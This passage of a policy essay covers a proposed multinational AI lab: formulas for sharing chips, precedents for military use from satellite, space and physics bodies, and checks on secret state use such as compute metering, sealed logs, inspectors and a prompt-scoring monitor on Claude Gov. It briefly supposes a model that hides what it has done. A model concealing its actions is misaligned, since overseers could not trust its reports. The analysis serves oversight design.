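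The 2021 regulation also requires the same security and quality of service for all users within a category, except on machines that serve industry. The governing board monitors how much of the EU's computing time goes to each country and can propose training where users lack the skills to benefit. Such training would help the member with 15 analysts more than extra chips would.

One exception is similar to the cyber agency's case. The executive director must grant direct access, outside the normal competition, when the EU considers a use essential for an emergency or for its security and defence. Only the EU can make the request, so a national agency would first have to persuade the EU to make it. For gigafactories, the governing board writes separate rules on security projects that use the EU's computing time. The 2026 regulation also removed a requirement that EuroHPC's supercomputers focus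 on civilian applications.

EuroHPC shows that states will accept a system in which paying more buys more computing time but not better service. It is weaker evidence that they would accept such a system for spy agencies, because most EuroHPC users do research or build products. Finishing a German climate model a week earlier doesn't threaten France, but at a joint lab, a member's additional computing time could make its partners less secure.

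### Dividing 10,000 chips

Suppose a joint lab sets aside 10,000 chips for its members' agencies, separate from those it needs for training, and only MacAskill's nine founders can use them. The United States holds 52 points of equity and each of the other eight founders holds 1.875, for a total of 67.

Equal shares would give each founder 1,111 chips. If the lab divided the chips by equity, the United States would get 52/67 of them, or about 7,761, and each smaller founder about 280. Dividing half the chips equally and half by equity would give the United States about 4,436 and each smaller founder about 695.

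The table also shows how long a search would take if it needed the whole pool for one day. It assumes that the work splits neatly across chips and that every founder has enough staff.

| Rule | US chips | Chips for each smaller founder | Days the US needs | Days a smaller founder needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1,111 | 1,111 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Shares by equity | 7,761 | 280 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
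| Even blend | 4,436 | 695 | 2.3 | 14.4 |

If computing power is divided by equity, the United States would finish about 34 days before the other founders even if all nine started on the same day. For a large enough task, unequal computing power has the same effect as unequal starting dates. The even blend cuts the US lead to about 12 days.

Each founder invests in proportion to its equity, so the United States would pay for 7,761 of the 10,000 chips, and shares by equity would give it exactly that many. It would get 3,325 fewer under the even blend and 6,650 fewer under equal shares, so it would want something else in return. Forethought's 2026 note suggests what its partners could offer, including skilled researchers, a share of the costs and priority access to advanced chips.

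A smaller founder would prefer equal shares, which would give it about four times what it paid for. But it might accept 280 chips if the alternative were an American project that shut it out, since chips have limited use without a frontier model to run on them. The smaller founders would do better by bargaining together, as the European countries did over Intelsat.

But they would not all want the same formula. Equal shares would give New Zealand as many chips as Japan, which has a far larger population and many more networks to defend. The Netherlands could object to shares based on cash contributions, because its most valuable contribution is its lithography machines. The draft treaty lets members contribute goods and services instead of money. If the founders credited the Netherlands with what the project would lose without those machines, its share could be well above 280 chips.

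The most likely compromise is to divide some of the chips equally and the rest by equity. MacAskill uses a similar blend elsewhere in the same design, distributing half of the cooperative countries' equity equally and half by population. The proportions would still be contentious. If half the chips were divided each way, the eight smaller founders would together have 5,564, more than the United States, which might be hard to accept for a government that had insisted on a majority of the votes. If about 4,150 were divided equally and 5,850 by equity, the United States would keep half and each of the others would get about 625. An even split between the United States and its partners might be easier to defend, because the draft treaty already puts half of the project's computing power on American soil.

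The lab would also need a rule for idle chips. Suppose it adopted equal shares, but each smaller founder had only enough analysts to use 300 chips. If the United States could use the idle chips, it would run 7,600, almost as many as under shares by equity. Reserving idle chips for their owners would prevent this but waste money. The lab could instead put them in a common pool for urgent needs. A small country under attack might then borrow 2,000 chips for two weeks.

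Whatever formula the founders choose, the smaller ones would want it written into the treaty before they joined. The division of computing power is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could otherwise change it by simple majority. The example leaves out the 33% of equity held by non-founders. If they received chips too, the American share by equity would fall to 5,200 chips and a smaller founder's to about 188.

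### Does simultaneous access remove the motive for relabelling?

The answer depends mainly on whether the common starting date comes before or after the vote on deployment. If all members must wait for a vote that takes three months, an agency that starts at once and calls its work an evaluation still gains those three months. Its lead may even be worth more, because every partner is waiting. A common date also does not prove that the others are keeping to it, so the suspicion that led the cautious member to relabel its work in the earlier example would remain unless members could check who was using the model.

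If all members may instead start using the model as soon as the lab finishes it, none of them has to wait, and they have little reason to relabel. But nine governments would then be openly using a model that none of them has voted to approve, which each might otherwise have done alone by relabelling. The vote would decide only whether other people could use the model.

Equal early access protects members from each other, because no member can use the model's first months against the others. Its supporters could therefore argue that the vote is unnecessary. But the vote also protects members from the model itself. If the model sometimes hides what it has done, equal access would put that flaw into nine countries' agencies at once, when a trial in one agency might have exposed it with less damage.

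Equal early access would also weaken a useful check. A member without the model has good reason to ask what its partners are doing with it and to demand a vote. If every member had the model, each government would risk its own access by raising a concern. Countries outside the lab, which have no vote, would have the most to worry about.

The lab could test each new model in one member's agency first, with members taking turns to go first. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing program, has a similar rule in its 2021 regulation: a country that already hosts one of the larger supercomputers must wait at least five years before it can compete to host the next generation. Taking turns would be fair over a decade but not in any one year, and a government that thought the next model would be decisive would be unhappy to go second.

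Giving every member access at the same time would also serve the cyber agency badly. The agency needs the model next week, while some of its partners may need months to clear their staff. The lab would have to make the agency wait for the slowest member, or give all nine members access so that one could defend its grid. Letting the agency go first would be safer, provided that the other members know it has started and can use the same version for the same purpose when they need it.

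## What military and security uses did earlier joint projects allow?

The charter also has to specify what an agency may do with the model, whichever agency goes first. Governments have written such rules for two satellite networks, a space station, a physics laboratory and a space agency. All five limited military use in some way, and in most cases some members' armed forces wanted to use what the project had built.

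### Intelsat's rule on military purposes

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Armed forces wanted such a network because it could reach remote places and might keep working after a nuclear strike on ground stations. According to Forethought, the US Defense Department hoped to use the civilian network for everything except classified communication. The department favoured geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because their ground stations were simple and potentially portable.

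The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973. Article III lets Intelsat's satellites provide "specialized" services "other than for military purposes", and applies the same exclusion to any separate satellites that Intelsat supplies for such services. It puts no similar condition on public services, so the treaty is narrower than the ban on military use that some later accounts describe.

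So what the exclusion covers depends on the definitions in Article I. Public services include telephone calls, telex, fax, data transmission and "leased circuits for any of these purposes". Specialized services are other satellite services, such as radio navigation, weather observation and surveys of the earth's resources. Article III therefore did not stop an air force from leasing a telephone line from Washington to Tokyo, but the exclusion would have applied if the air force had wanted Intelsat to carry a navigation signal for its bombers.

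The most natural reading of the treaty is that Intelsat's ordinary services were open to military users. Public services had to be "available for use by the public", but the treaty counts leased lines among them even though each is reserved for one customer, so a line reserved for an air force could also qualify. The treaty also requires Intelsat to charge all applicants the same rate for the same type of use, so an army would have paid the same as a bank.

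The US military behaved as if Intelsat's military exclusion did not cover ordinary telephone circuits. LaVean (1975), in *An Analysis of the Feasibility of Increased Dependence on Commercial Communications Satellites*, a study for the Defense Department, reported that the department's communications agency was leasing nearly 200 long-distance satellite links from commercial companies. The figure does not separate Intelsat's satellites from American domestic ones. However, LaVean quoted the exclusion and still priced Intelsat circuits for defence traffic, which suggests that defence engineers thought such use was allowed. The study also expected Intelsat, together with a Soviet satellite system, to carry the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was meant for nuclear crises but was technically an ordinary message service.

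Governments could use satellites outside Intelsat for their most sensitive traffic. A state that planned its own satellites for public traffic had to consult Intelsat first, but the treaty exempted separate satellites used "solely for national security purposes". The United States already had such a system. Its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had first negotiated with Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat's satellites, but the talks failed. In 1964 the government decided to build its own system, which began operating in 1967.

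The Pentagon then divided its traffic between military and commercial satellites. It wanted military satellites to resist jamming and physical attack, serve mobile forces and stay under its own control. LaVean found that each of these features raised the cost, making it impractical to put all defence traffic on military satellites. LaVean also found that moving suitable traffic to commercial satellites could save more than $100 million a year compared with using lines on the ground.

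The US Communications Satellite Act of 1962 allowed separate government satellites for "unique governmental needs" or where the national interest required them, and these terms were open to interpretation. Senators Frank Church and Albert Gore agreed in debate that saving taxpayers a great deal of money would be in the national interest. Officials later used a test of "unique and vital" needs and then, according to LaVean, issued other guidance that avoided having to define those words. The later guidance favoured private suppliers, so more military traffic moved onto shared satellites. LaVean judged that by 1975 this use was growing without an adequate policy.

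### How Intelsat's members decided

Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes. It could settle routine matters alone, but 14 kinds of important decision required 72.6 per cent, 12.5 percentage points more than it held. The United States would be in a similar position under MacAskill's design, where it would need 14.7 points beyond its own votes for a deployment.

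If Intelsat's members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

Forethought found that members in fact made most decisions unanimously. The voting record alone does not show whether the extra 12.5 per cent made the United States listen to its allies before a vote, or whether the allies saw little point in opposing a country that had a majority, the best satellites and the only rockets to launch them.

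The 1971 treaty capped the American share at 40 per cent and gave the decision on specialized uses to an Assembly in which every state had one vote. Approval required two thirds of the states present and voting. The Assembly normally met only every two years, but it could approve uses through general rules as well as one at a time. The treaty excluded military specialized uses, so members would have had to amend it before the Assembly could approve one.

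For ordinary services, by contrast, no member had to ask the others' permission. Each investor's share in Intelsat depended on its use of the satellites, and votes on the governing board depended on the shares. In principle, a country below the cap could therefore gain votes by making more military calls.

Another of the Assembly's rules would have made it easy to relabel a substantive matter as procedural. Substantive matters needed two thirds of the votes and procedural matters needed a simple majority, but a simple majority also settled any disagreement about which kind a matter was. If Intelsat had 80 member states and the minimum of 41 attended, a substantive proposal would have needed 28 votes, but 21 states could have declared it procedural and then passed it on their own. A joint lab that let a simple majority decide what counts as deployment would have the same weakness.

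### Inmarsat and the meaning of "peaceful"

Inmarsat began in 1979 as a satellite service for ships, especially ships in distress. Article 3 of its convention required the organisation to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". This requirement applied to all its services, unlike Intelsat's exclusion, so Inmarsat had to decide which naval uses were peaceful.

According to Inmarsat's general counsel (Auckenthaler, 1995, *Recent Developments at Inmarsat*), the organisation had previously interpreted the clause to mean that a ship in an armed conflict could use the satellites only for distress calls, safety and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995 it also allowed peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council to use them, even while fighting. The member states shared this view. The legal basis was contested, and Wolf von Noorden devoted an article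 in the Journal of Space Law to the use of Inmarsat by armed forces as "a question of treaty interpretation".

The newer reading judged a ship's use of Inmarsat by who had approved the operation rather than by what the ship was doing. This is a reasonable position, because the Security Council's task is to keep or restore peace, and a force acting for it arguably has a peaceful purpose. But a frigate that fires missiles is engaged in armed conflict whoever authorised it. If two navies fought each other using identical Inmarsat terminals, one navy's use could count as peaceful and the other's could be forbidden, although both crews were doing the same thing.

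In practice, Inmarsat restricted the ships under both of its readings of the clause. But the clause bound the organisation, so one could argue for a third reading, which Inmarsat did not adopt, that it acted peacefully as long as it sold telephone calls, whatever its customers did with them. A joint lab's charter would be ambiguous in the same way if it required the lab to act peacefully without mentioning the agencies that use its models.

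The meaning of Inmarsat's clause changed while its wording stayed the same, partly because the clause was so hard to amend. Amendments needed ratification by two thirds of the member states, and those states' designated investors had to hold two thirds of the investment shares. Amendments to cover aircraft took four years to come into force, and those for users on land had still not done so after more than six.

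The members had also learned to avoid such delays in commercial matters. In December 1994 they met to decide whether Inmarsat could set up a separate company for satellite telephones, a project costing almost $3 billion. The convention did not mention such companies, and Auckenthaler concedes that the drafting history hardly supported this. The members approved it by acclamation anyway. Auckenthaler defends the decision as "dynamic" interpretation. Membership had grown from 28 states to 75, and in this view the founders' intentions should not override what the current members want.

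That defence is fair when all the members take part in the decision. It is less reassuring to a state that joined because of the founders' promise and is later in the minority. A small member of a joint lab might accept a peaceful-use clause instead of a veto, and the other members might then reinterpret the clause ten years later.

The clause no longer covers the operation of the satellites. Inmarsat's satellites passed to a private company in 1999, and the intergovernmental organisation that remained now supervises maritime safety services. The current convention, published by IMSO (2024), still requires the organisation to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, but this now applies to how it carries out that supervision. The company that owns the satellites sells services to armed forces.

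Inmarsat's members were working with the word "peaceful", whose meaning governments had disputed since the start of the space age. *The New Space Age* describes two interpretations of the word in space law. The Soviet Union took it to mean non-military. The United States took it to mean non-aggressive, so that armed forces could operate in space as long as they did not attack anyone, and this interpretation prevailed.

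The two interpretations might give the same answer for the cyber agency in the opening case, because defending a power grid isn't aggressive and a civilian agency could do it. They would differ for an army unit defending its own networks. Neither helps much when an intelligence service breaks into a foreign network to learn whether an attack is coming, because its government would call this defence but the country that owned the network probably wouldn't.

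### The space station's rule on who decides

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states are partners in the International Space Station. Their 1998 agreement calls the station civil and limits it to peaceful purposes, but does not define them. Under Article 9, the partner that provides a part of the station decides whether a proposed use of that part is peaceful.

The partner that judges whether a use is peaceful is often, but not always, the user. Europe built the Columbus laboratory and keeps 51 per cent of its research capacity, while the United States has 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent. Europe would judge whether a Pentagon experiment in the American share of Columbus was peaceful, but the United States would judge the same experiment if the Pentagon moved it to the American laboratory. Article 9 bars Europe from using its power over Columbus to deny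 the Americans electricity or other shared resources.

The United States had insisted on this freedom from the start. In a 1988 letter accompanying an earlier version of the agreement, it reserved the right to use its own parts of the station for national security purposes, as it defined them, and accepted that other partners would decide how theirs could be used.

Military sponsors have since used the station for research. In 2009 a camera developed for the US Navy's research office to study coastal waters was installed on the outside of Japan's laboratory. Because the laboratory was Japan's, Japan had the right to decide whether this use was peaceful. It had for decades interpreted "peaceful" in space policy as non-military, but a 2008 law had opened its space programme to defensive uses. Such a camera can help marine scientists and also help a navy plan a landing, so its purpose can't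 be determined from the hardware alone.

The rule has avoided many arguments over what a word means. It works partly because each of the station's modules has a known owner and astronauts from several countries live among the equipment. The stakes are also limited, since a navy can learn about coastal waters from the station but is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over the other partners.

The agreement treats outsiders more strictly. The partners trusted each other's judgement about peaceful use, but a partner that wants to let a non-partner country or its companies use a laboratory must notify the others and get their consensus. A similar rule in a joint AI lab would stop a member from passing its access to a private bank or a foreign ally without the other members' agreement.

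### CERN and the European Space Agency

The strictest clause is in CERN's 1953 convention, under which the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The member states' Council runs the organisation, and disputes about the convention that the Council cannot resolve can go to the International Court of Justice.

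CERN's duty to publish prevents any member from gaining a private military lead from its research. A member's army can use what it learns from CERN's papers, because the clause limits only the laboratory's own work, not later uses of it, but every other army can read the same papers. A secret military project inside CERN would breach the duty to publish even if its sponsor called it basic physics.

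CERN's clause has held up well, though it may not have faced much pressure. In 1953 governments feared that nuclear research would have military uses, but CERN's particle physics gave armed forces little they could use directly. A joint AI lab would face far more demand for military uses, and it could not rely on publication, because a published list of flaws in power-grid software would help intruders as well as defenders. Petropoulos and colleagues name their proposal after CERN, but it would give full members access to "upper-tier security models", which is close to the reverse of CERN's rule.

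The European Space Agency (ESA) has moved further from the apparent meaning of its peaceful-purposes clause. Its 1975 convention provides for cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes", and for many years members treated it as a civilian body that left defence to others. In the early 2000s, ESA's management concluded that the convention did not prevent it from developing systems for defence and security bodies. This matched the prevailing interpretation elsewhere in space law, which read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". ESA then worked on European programmes with security users, including the navigation system Galileo and an earth observation system whose original name included "security".

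In November 2025, ministers from ESA's member states met in Bremen and committed more than €1 billion to a programme called European Resilience from Space. It is meant to give governments secure imaging, navigation and communications for defence and civilian emergencies. The ministers did not amend the convention, so ESA entered 2026 with an explicit defence role under the same clause as in 1975.

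Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made European governments much more willing to spend on defence, and doubts about American support added to the pressure. The governments that owned the agency made the decision openly, and satellites that detect troop movements may help prevent a war, so it would be too cynical to call the result a trick. But someone who had read only the words "exclusively peaceful" in 1975 would probably not have predicted this decision.

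ESA members that dislike such changes have a safeguard, because most of the agency's large programmes are optional. A state that stays out of one does not pay for it or vote on it, so neutral members such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland can decide separately about each defence programme. This works well for satellites, because Austria can stay out of a reconnaissance programme and still share a weather satellite. It would work less well for a joint lab, because a neutral member that refused to use a model for defence would already have helped pay to train a model that others used for defence.

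### Banning uses, judging alone or deciding together

The five projects combine three approaches to military use.

| Project | Limit on military use | Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | No specialized services for military purposes; public services open | The Assembly for permitted specialized uses; nobody for ordinary calls | Armed forces leased commercial circuits and built their own satellites for sensitive traffic |
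| Inmarsat | Exclusively peaceful purposes | The organisation and its member states | From distress and humanitarian calls to combat under UN auspices |
| Space station | Peaceful purposes | The partner that provides the part | Research with military sponsors |
| CERN | No work for military requirements; results published | The Council, then the International Court of Justice | Little sign of change |
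| ESA | Exclusively peaceful purposes | The member states | From civilian programmes to an explicit defence role |

A ban on military use is the easiest rule to state, and it reassures members that fear each other's armies. A joint lab that adopted one would first have to define a military user. The NSA belongs to the US Defense Department, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency, and Germany's BSI answers to the interior ministry, but all three help defend their countries' networks. A ban on military users would exclude the NSA and admit the BSI, even if both wanted to protect a power grid in the same way. A ban on military purposes would be fairer, but someone would have to judge the purpose of each use.

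A ban would also remove one of the main reasons for governments to pay for the lab. CERN could do without military users because its members wanted physics research. In the Oxford Martin proposal, stronger military capabilities are among the benefits meant to attract members.

If each member judges its own use, agencies can start quickly and keep their plans secret. But each member's description of its own work would be final, so it would no longer need to relabel anything. The space station's rule is somewhat stricter, because the owner of a module judges how it is used, and the owner may not be the user. A joint lab could copy this by letting the country that hosts a data centre judge the uses of its chips, but smaller members without data centres would then have no uses to judge. In MacAskill's design, half of the computing power would be on American soil, so the United States would judge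 its own agencies' work there and could also refuse everyone else's.

Joint decisions protect those members better, and they have not prevented security uses. Inmarsat's members came to allow use by UN forces, and ESA's members took on defence work. But a cyber agency cannot wait for an assembly that meets every two years, and it may not want to describe its weak points to eight other governments. General rules like Intelsat's would partly solve these problems. Members could approve a type of work in advance, such as repairing a member's own civilian networks, and an agency would then only have to show that its work was of that type.

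### How far words stretch

Inmarsat and ESA both came to allow more military activity under the term "peaceful" without changing their treaties. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and both organisations worked in space, where the American interpretation of the word already had wide support. But a joint lab would face the same pressures. Members' security services wanted what the organisation could supply, amending the treaty was slow or politically difficult, and the governments that wanted the change were the ones that interpreted the clause.

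Inmarsat's members knew that they were allowing forces in combat to use the satellites, and a member that objected could argue against it. Partners have no such chance when one agency relabels its own operation as a test. But the vagueness of "peaceful" makes both possible, and a government that has seen its partners reinterpret the word together may feel less guilty about doing so alone.

Some of the rules were harder to stretch because they depended on facts that others could check. Intelsat's engineers could tell a telephone circuit from a navigation service. A state could look up whether the Security Council had authorised an operation, though lawyers might still disagree about whether a coalition under national command was acting under the Council's "auspices". Anyone could see whether CERN had published a result. The word "peaceful" on its own gave members much less to check. A charter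 that permitted "defensive" use of a model would have the same problem. One that permitted an agency to scan networks its own government operates would at least give an inspector something to look for.

### Why a model is harder to divide than a satellite

Satellite operators could often physically separate military from civilian use. LaVean describes Marisat, an American system planned for 1976 that would serve merchant ships on one set of radio frequencies and US Navy ships on another. Both would use the same satellite, but an engineer could switch off the Navy's part and leave the merchant ships connected. Intelsat could likewise refuse a navigation service and keep carrying telephone calls.

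Satellite frequencies can be set aside for military use, but a general-purpose AI model can't be divided that way. The same weights can draft a budget, find a flaw in grid software and work out how to exploit that flaw on someone else's grid. The lab could offer a version that refuses to write attack code, but defenders sometimes need to demonstrate an attack to fix the weakness. Intelsat's distinction between types of service would therefore do little to limit military and security uses of a joint lab's models. If the lab's charter left "ordinary" use open to everyone and restricted "specialized" military use, an intelligence service could do much of its work through ordinary access.

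A model may also help an army write its plans, whereas a telephone satellite only carries messages that the army has already written. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war lets a neutral country leave its telegraph and wireless services open to the warring sides, provided that it treats them alike. This rule for relaying messages is much harder to apply to a service that produces intelligence. A neutral member of a joint lab might object to its model choosing an army's targets, even if it accepted the army's use of its satellites for calls.

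A member's use of a model is also harder for other governments to observe than its use of a satellite. They can track a satellite's orbit and often tell what kind of equipment it carries. Inmarsat had put more than 50,000 mobile terminals into service by 1995, each assigned to a user, and a ship's part in a war is usually public knowledge. Members couldn't learn from this what people said on an encrypted call, but they had a rough idea of who was using the network and how much. An analyst's session with a model leaves no trace outside the data centre. The lab may have detailed logs and could learn more from them than Inmarsat ever knew about a call, but only if the model runs on the lab's computers and the member lets the lab read the logs. Forethought suggests that AI might one day monitor whether anyone is using a model for military purposes.

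The most serious difference between Intelsat and a joint lab may be that Intelsat's members had an alternative. When the shared network did not suit the Pentagon, it built its own satellites, which the treaty expressly allowed. Intelsat therefore never had to decide whether to carry the most secret traffic of its most powerful member. A joint lab is supposed to have the best models, and in some designs countries would give up training their own. An agency that could not use the lab's model for secret work might have only an older or weaker one, so its government would have a much stronger reason to stretch the lab's rules than the Pentagon had to stretch Intelsat's.

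Founders could adopt an exemption like Intelsat's by letting members train separate models for national security. Intelsat's exemption did its partners little harm, because separate military satellites did not make the shared ones more dangerous. But a second frontier lab, working in secret and not subject to any vote by the members, would defeat much of the purpose of building one together.

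## Can a joint lab oversee uses that a member keeps secret?

A member without a secret model of its own will want to use the shared one for secret work, and its partners will want proof that this work follows the rules. For example, the charter might let an agency search for flaws in its own country's networks but not in its partners' networks. That rule protects the partners only if someone can tell whose networks the agency is searching. The surest way to check is to read the agency's queries to the model, which few agencies would allow.

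They have good reason to refuse. Suppose the cyber agency in the opening case finds strange code on a controller at one substation and asks the model who might have written it. Anyone who reads the request learns that the agency has found the intruders, and where. An intelligence service would give away more by asking about flaws in a particular foreign telephone exchange. The question would reveal its target and suggest that it already has a copy of the exchange's software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists exposure of sensitive information among the main risks even when rival states only do safety research together.

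Governments have found ways to keep some track of a secret use without learning the secret, both in nuclear inspections and in Europe's satellite navigation system.

### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It also requires those countries to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material in peaceful use, under a system known as safeguards. Neither rule covers a submarine reactor, which is military but not a weapon. The model text for inspection agreements, INFCIRC/153, addresses this case in paragraph 14 (reprinted as IAEA, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, 1972).

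Carlson (2021) explains the procedure in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use*. The state first informs the IAEA that it intends to move material into a military activity and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. While the material is outside safeguards, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of that material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for example when spent fuel leaves a submarine for civilian storage.

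The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Inspectors would know how much uranium was aboard the submarine and how enriched it was, but not how the reactor worked or where the submarine went.

The weakness is that the IAEA may be unable to confirm during those years that the fuel has not gone into a bomb. Carlson thinks the treaty's negotiators never dealt with this properly. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), the committee that drafted paragraph 14 worked from a note by the IAEA's Director General that already allowed for material outside safeguards. Carlson writes that the committee wanted to keep the exemption as narrow as possible. Carlson also thinks that nothing in the documents forbids some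 checking during the military use if the state agrees, and that the IAEA's board should reject an arrangement that leaves too much in doubt.

Other lawyers and officials read the clause differently. InDepthNews' *IAEA Safeguards the Continuing Challenge of Nuclear Submarines* disputes the Director General's claim that states may take safeguarded material for military use. By contrast, Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, which set up a separate European inspection system, says safeguards may not extend to material in special processing for defence, or to material that a state has placed in a military establishment under an operational plan after that processing (*Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*).

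No country has yet taken submarine fuel out of safeguards under paragraph 14. Carlson expected Australia or Brazil to go first and set the precedent. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its pact with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Brazil is building its own under a similar clause in an agreement it shares with Argentina. Both were still discussing terms with the IAEA in 2025, and neither had a nuclear-powered submarine in service in 2026. Australia expects its first in the early 2030s. China has objected to leaving the terms to the parties. A Chinese paper on the IAEA's website calls for an intergovernmental discussion of the AUKUS case and describes an April 2025 workshop that representatives of 33 member states attended.

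A joint lab could copy the procedure. A member would tell the lab that one agency planned six weeks of secret work of a permitted kind, promise not to target other members, and report how much computing power it used. The lab would agree to the dates and the reports without learning the target, and its ordinary checks would resume in the seventh week.

Model weights are harder to account for than uranium, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh. A member can easily copy the weights, so returning one copy doesn't prove that it has kept none. The lab would do better to measure computing power, which a member can't copy. The lab would also have less time to detect misuse. A state would need a workshop and weeks or months to turn submarine fuel into a bomb, while an agency could move from a permitted task to a forbidden one between two requests.

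### Galileo's restricted signal

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, broadcasts the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments. This signal is harder to jam or fake than the open one, and police forces, border guards and armies can use it. Decision No 1104/2011/EU sets the rules for using it.

Every EU member state has a right to unlimited and uninterrupted access to Galileo's encrypted signal anywhere in the world. Each state decides, without a vote by the others, whether to use the signal, who its users are and what they may do with it. But a state that uses the signal must name a responsible authority, which sorts users into groups and manages their access rights. The authority obtains the decryption keys from Galileo's security centre and passes them to the users, so someone in each of these countries is accountable for every key.

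The authorities must also meet common minimum standards, for instance for protecting keys and receivers. The European Commission checks compliance, including through audits and inspections. An auditor can check whether a police force has lost a receiver without asking whom the police were following.

Secrecy is easy in Galileo because navigation signals travel only from the satellites to the user. A receiver calculates its position from these signals and sends nothing back, so Galileo's operators cannot use the signal to learn where a user is. A hosted model, by contrast, has to receive a user's question before it can answer.

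Galileo's members also have less to fear from each other than a joint lab's members would. A French patrol boat crew that uses Galileo to find its exact position does no harm to Spain, so Spain can accept that France alone decides how to use the signal. If France had the same freedom with a model that finds software flaws, Spain would have to trust that the French were not looking for flaws in Spanish networks. A joint lab could borrow the responsible authority more easily than any other part of Galileo's system. The lab would then deal with one cleared office in each country, and that office could know things about an agency's work that the lab did not.

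### What a lab could check without reading the requests

If the model runs on the lab's own computers, the lab can learn a good deal from the outside.

The lab knows which model version each agency is using. This reveals almost nothing about the agency's work, but it matters because the lab may let only a few approved teams use a version that writes attack code.

The amount of *computing power* a member uses reveals more. In the earlier invented example, one cleared analyst could direct 20 chips, so forty analysts would keep 800 busy. If the cyber agency declared a search of one power grid and then ran 5,000 chips for a month, the lab would have reason to ask why, though the grid's software might just be larger than anyone had thought. Usage figures can also reveal secrets. If a foreign intelligence service's use tripled in the week before a trade summit, its partners could guess the reason.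 Giving the other members only weekly totals, a month late, would hide most of this but would also delay the discovery of any abuse.

The *number of users* is easy to count if the lab issues the logins and the agency keeps the list of names. The lab would notice if forty users became four thousand, but not if one login fed a program that served a whole ministry. The count is therefore a weak check unless the lab compares it with the computing power the agency uses.

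An agency could also *declare a category* of use from an agreed list, such as repairing its own government's networks. It could still lie, but it would then have made a definite false statement and could less easily claim to have misunderstood the rules. The lab could enforce the declaration for some categories. For network repair, for example, the agency would register the addresses of its own networks, and a gateway would block the model from connecting to any others, without recording what passed through. But the gateway couldn't stop an analyst from copying an attack the model wrote and trying it elsewhere by hand.

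Software could look for forbidden uses without showing anyone the text. A similar program already runs on Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude for American security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the program gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program cannot block a request. A joint lab could go further and receive a daily count of high scores, but the count would include false alarms. If an agency's programs made 200,000 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the lab would see 200 alarms a day even if nothing was wrong. Defensive work would probably cause more false alarms, since testing a repair can require writing the attack it is supposed to stop.

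*Sealed logs* would preserve evidence for a dispute. Each night, the lab's computers would encrypt the day's requests and answers and compute a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The lab would send the fingerprint to every member. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but members could use it to detect any later change to the log. The agency, the lab and an agreed judge would each keep one part of the key, and any two parts would open the file. The lab could therefore open a log with the judge's consent, but not alone.

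An intelligence service would probably insist that nobody be able to open its logs without its part of the key. The other members could accept this if the charter treated refusing to supply that part as a breach of the rules. The service could then still protect a source, but only by giving up its access for a while.

*Cleared inspectors* could find out what the agency was trying to do, which the other checks can't show. An inspector would read a sample of the log in a secure room and report only whether the use matched its declared category. But a Japanese inspector, for example, who learned of a flaw in a widely used router would be under pressure to tell the Japanese government. The model nuclear agreement requires the inspected state's consent to each inspector, and members of a joint lab would want the same right. If a member rejected every inspector, the other members would at least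 see that.

### Which checks survive a move to a secret data centre

Most of these checks work because the lab runs the computers. If a member takes a copy of the weights, then for most of them the lab has to rely on the member's promise to comply.

| Check | Hosted access | Copy in a member's secret data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The lab knows it | The member can retrain the copy without telling anyone |
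| Computing power | The lab meters it | Others can only estimate it, for example from chip purchases |
| Number of users | The lab counts logins | The member's word |
| Declared category | The lab can compare it with usage and network connections | Survives as a promise |
| Sealed logs | Complete, because the lab's computers write them | Cover only the machines that the member admits to |
| Cleared inspectors | Can compare the logs with the declaration | See what the member lets them see |

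Claude Gov is a real example of the right-hand column. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Once the model was running, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its usage policy was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

A joint lab does keep one kind of influence, because a model in use does not change and a member that wants a better one has to come back to the lab. The lab could refuse to supply the next version to a member that would not explain how it used the last one. This influence is stronger when models improve quickly, but it does not prevent the damage a member could do with the copy it already has.

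Sealed computers might be a compromise. The AUKUS partners plan to deliver the reactors for Australia's submarines as welded units with the fuel inside, so that Australia never needs to open them. A joint lab could likewise install its own locked computers, containing a meter and a log, in a member's secure building. The requests would never leave the building, and inspectors could examine the seals and collect the meter readings without seeing the agency's work. However, the member would have unsupervised access to the computers for months and a strong reason to try to open them.

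### Research on checking AI use in confidence

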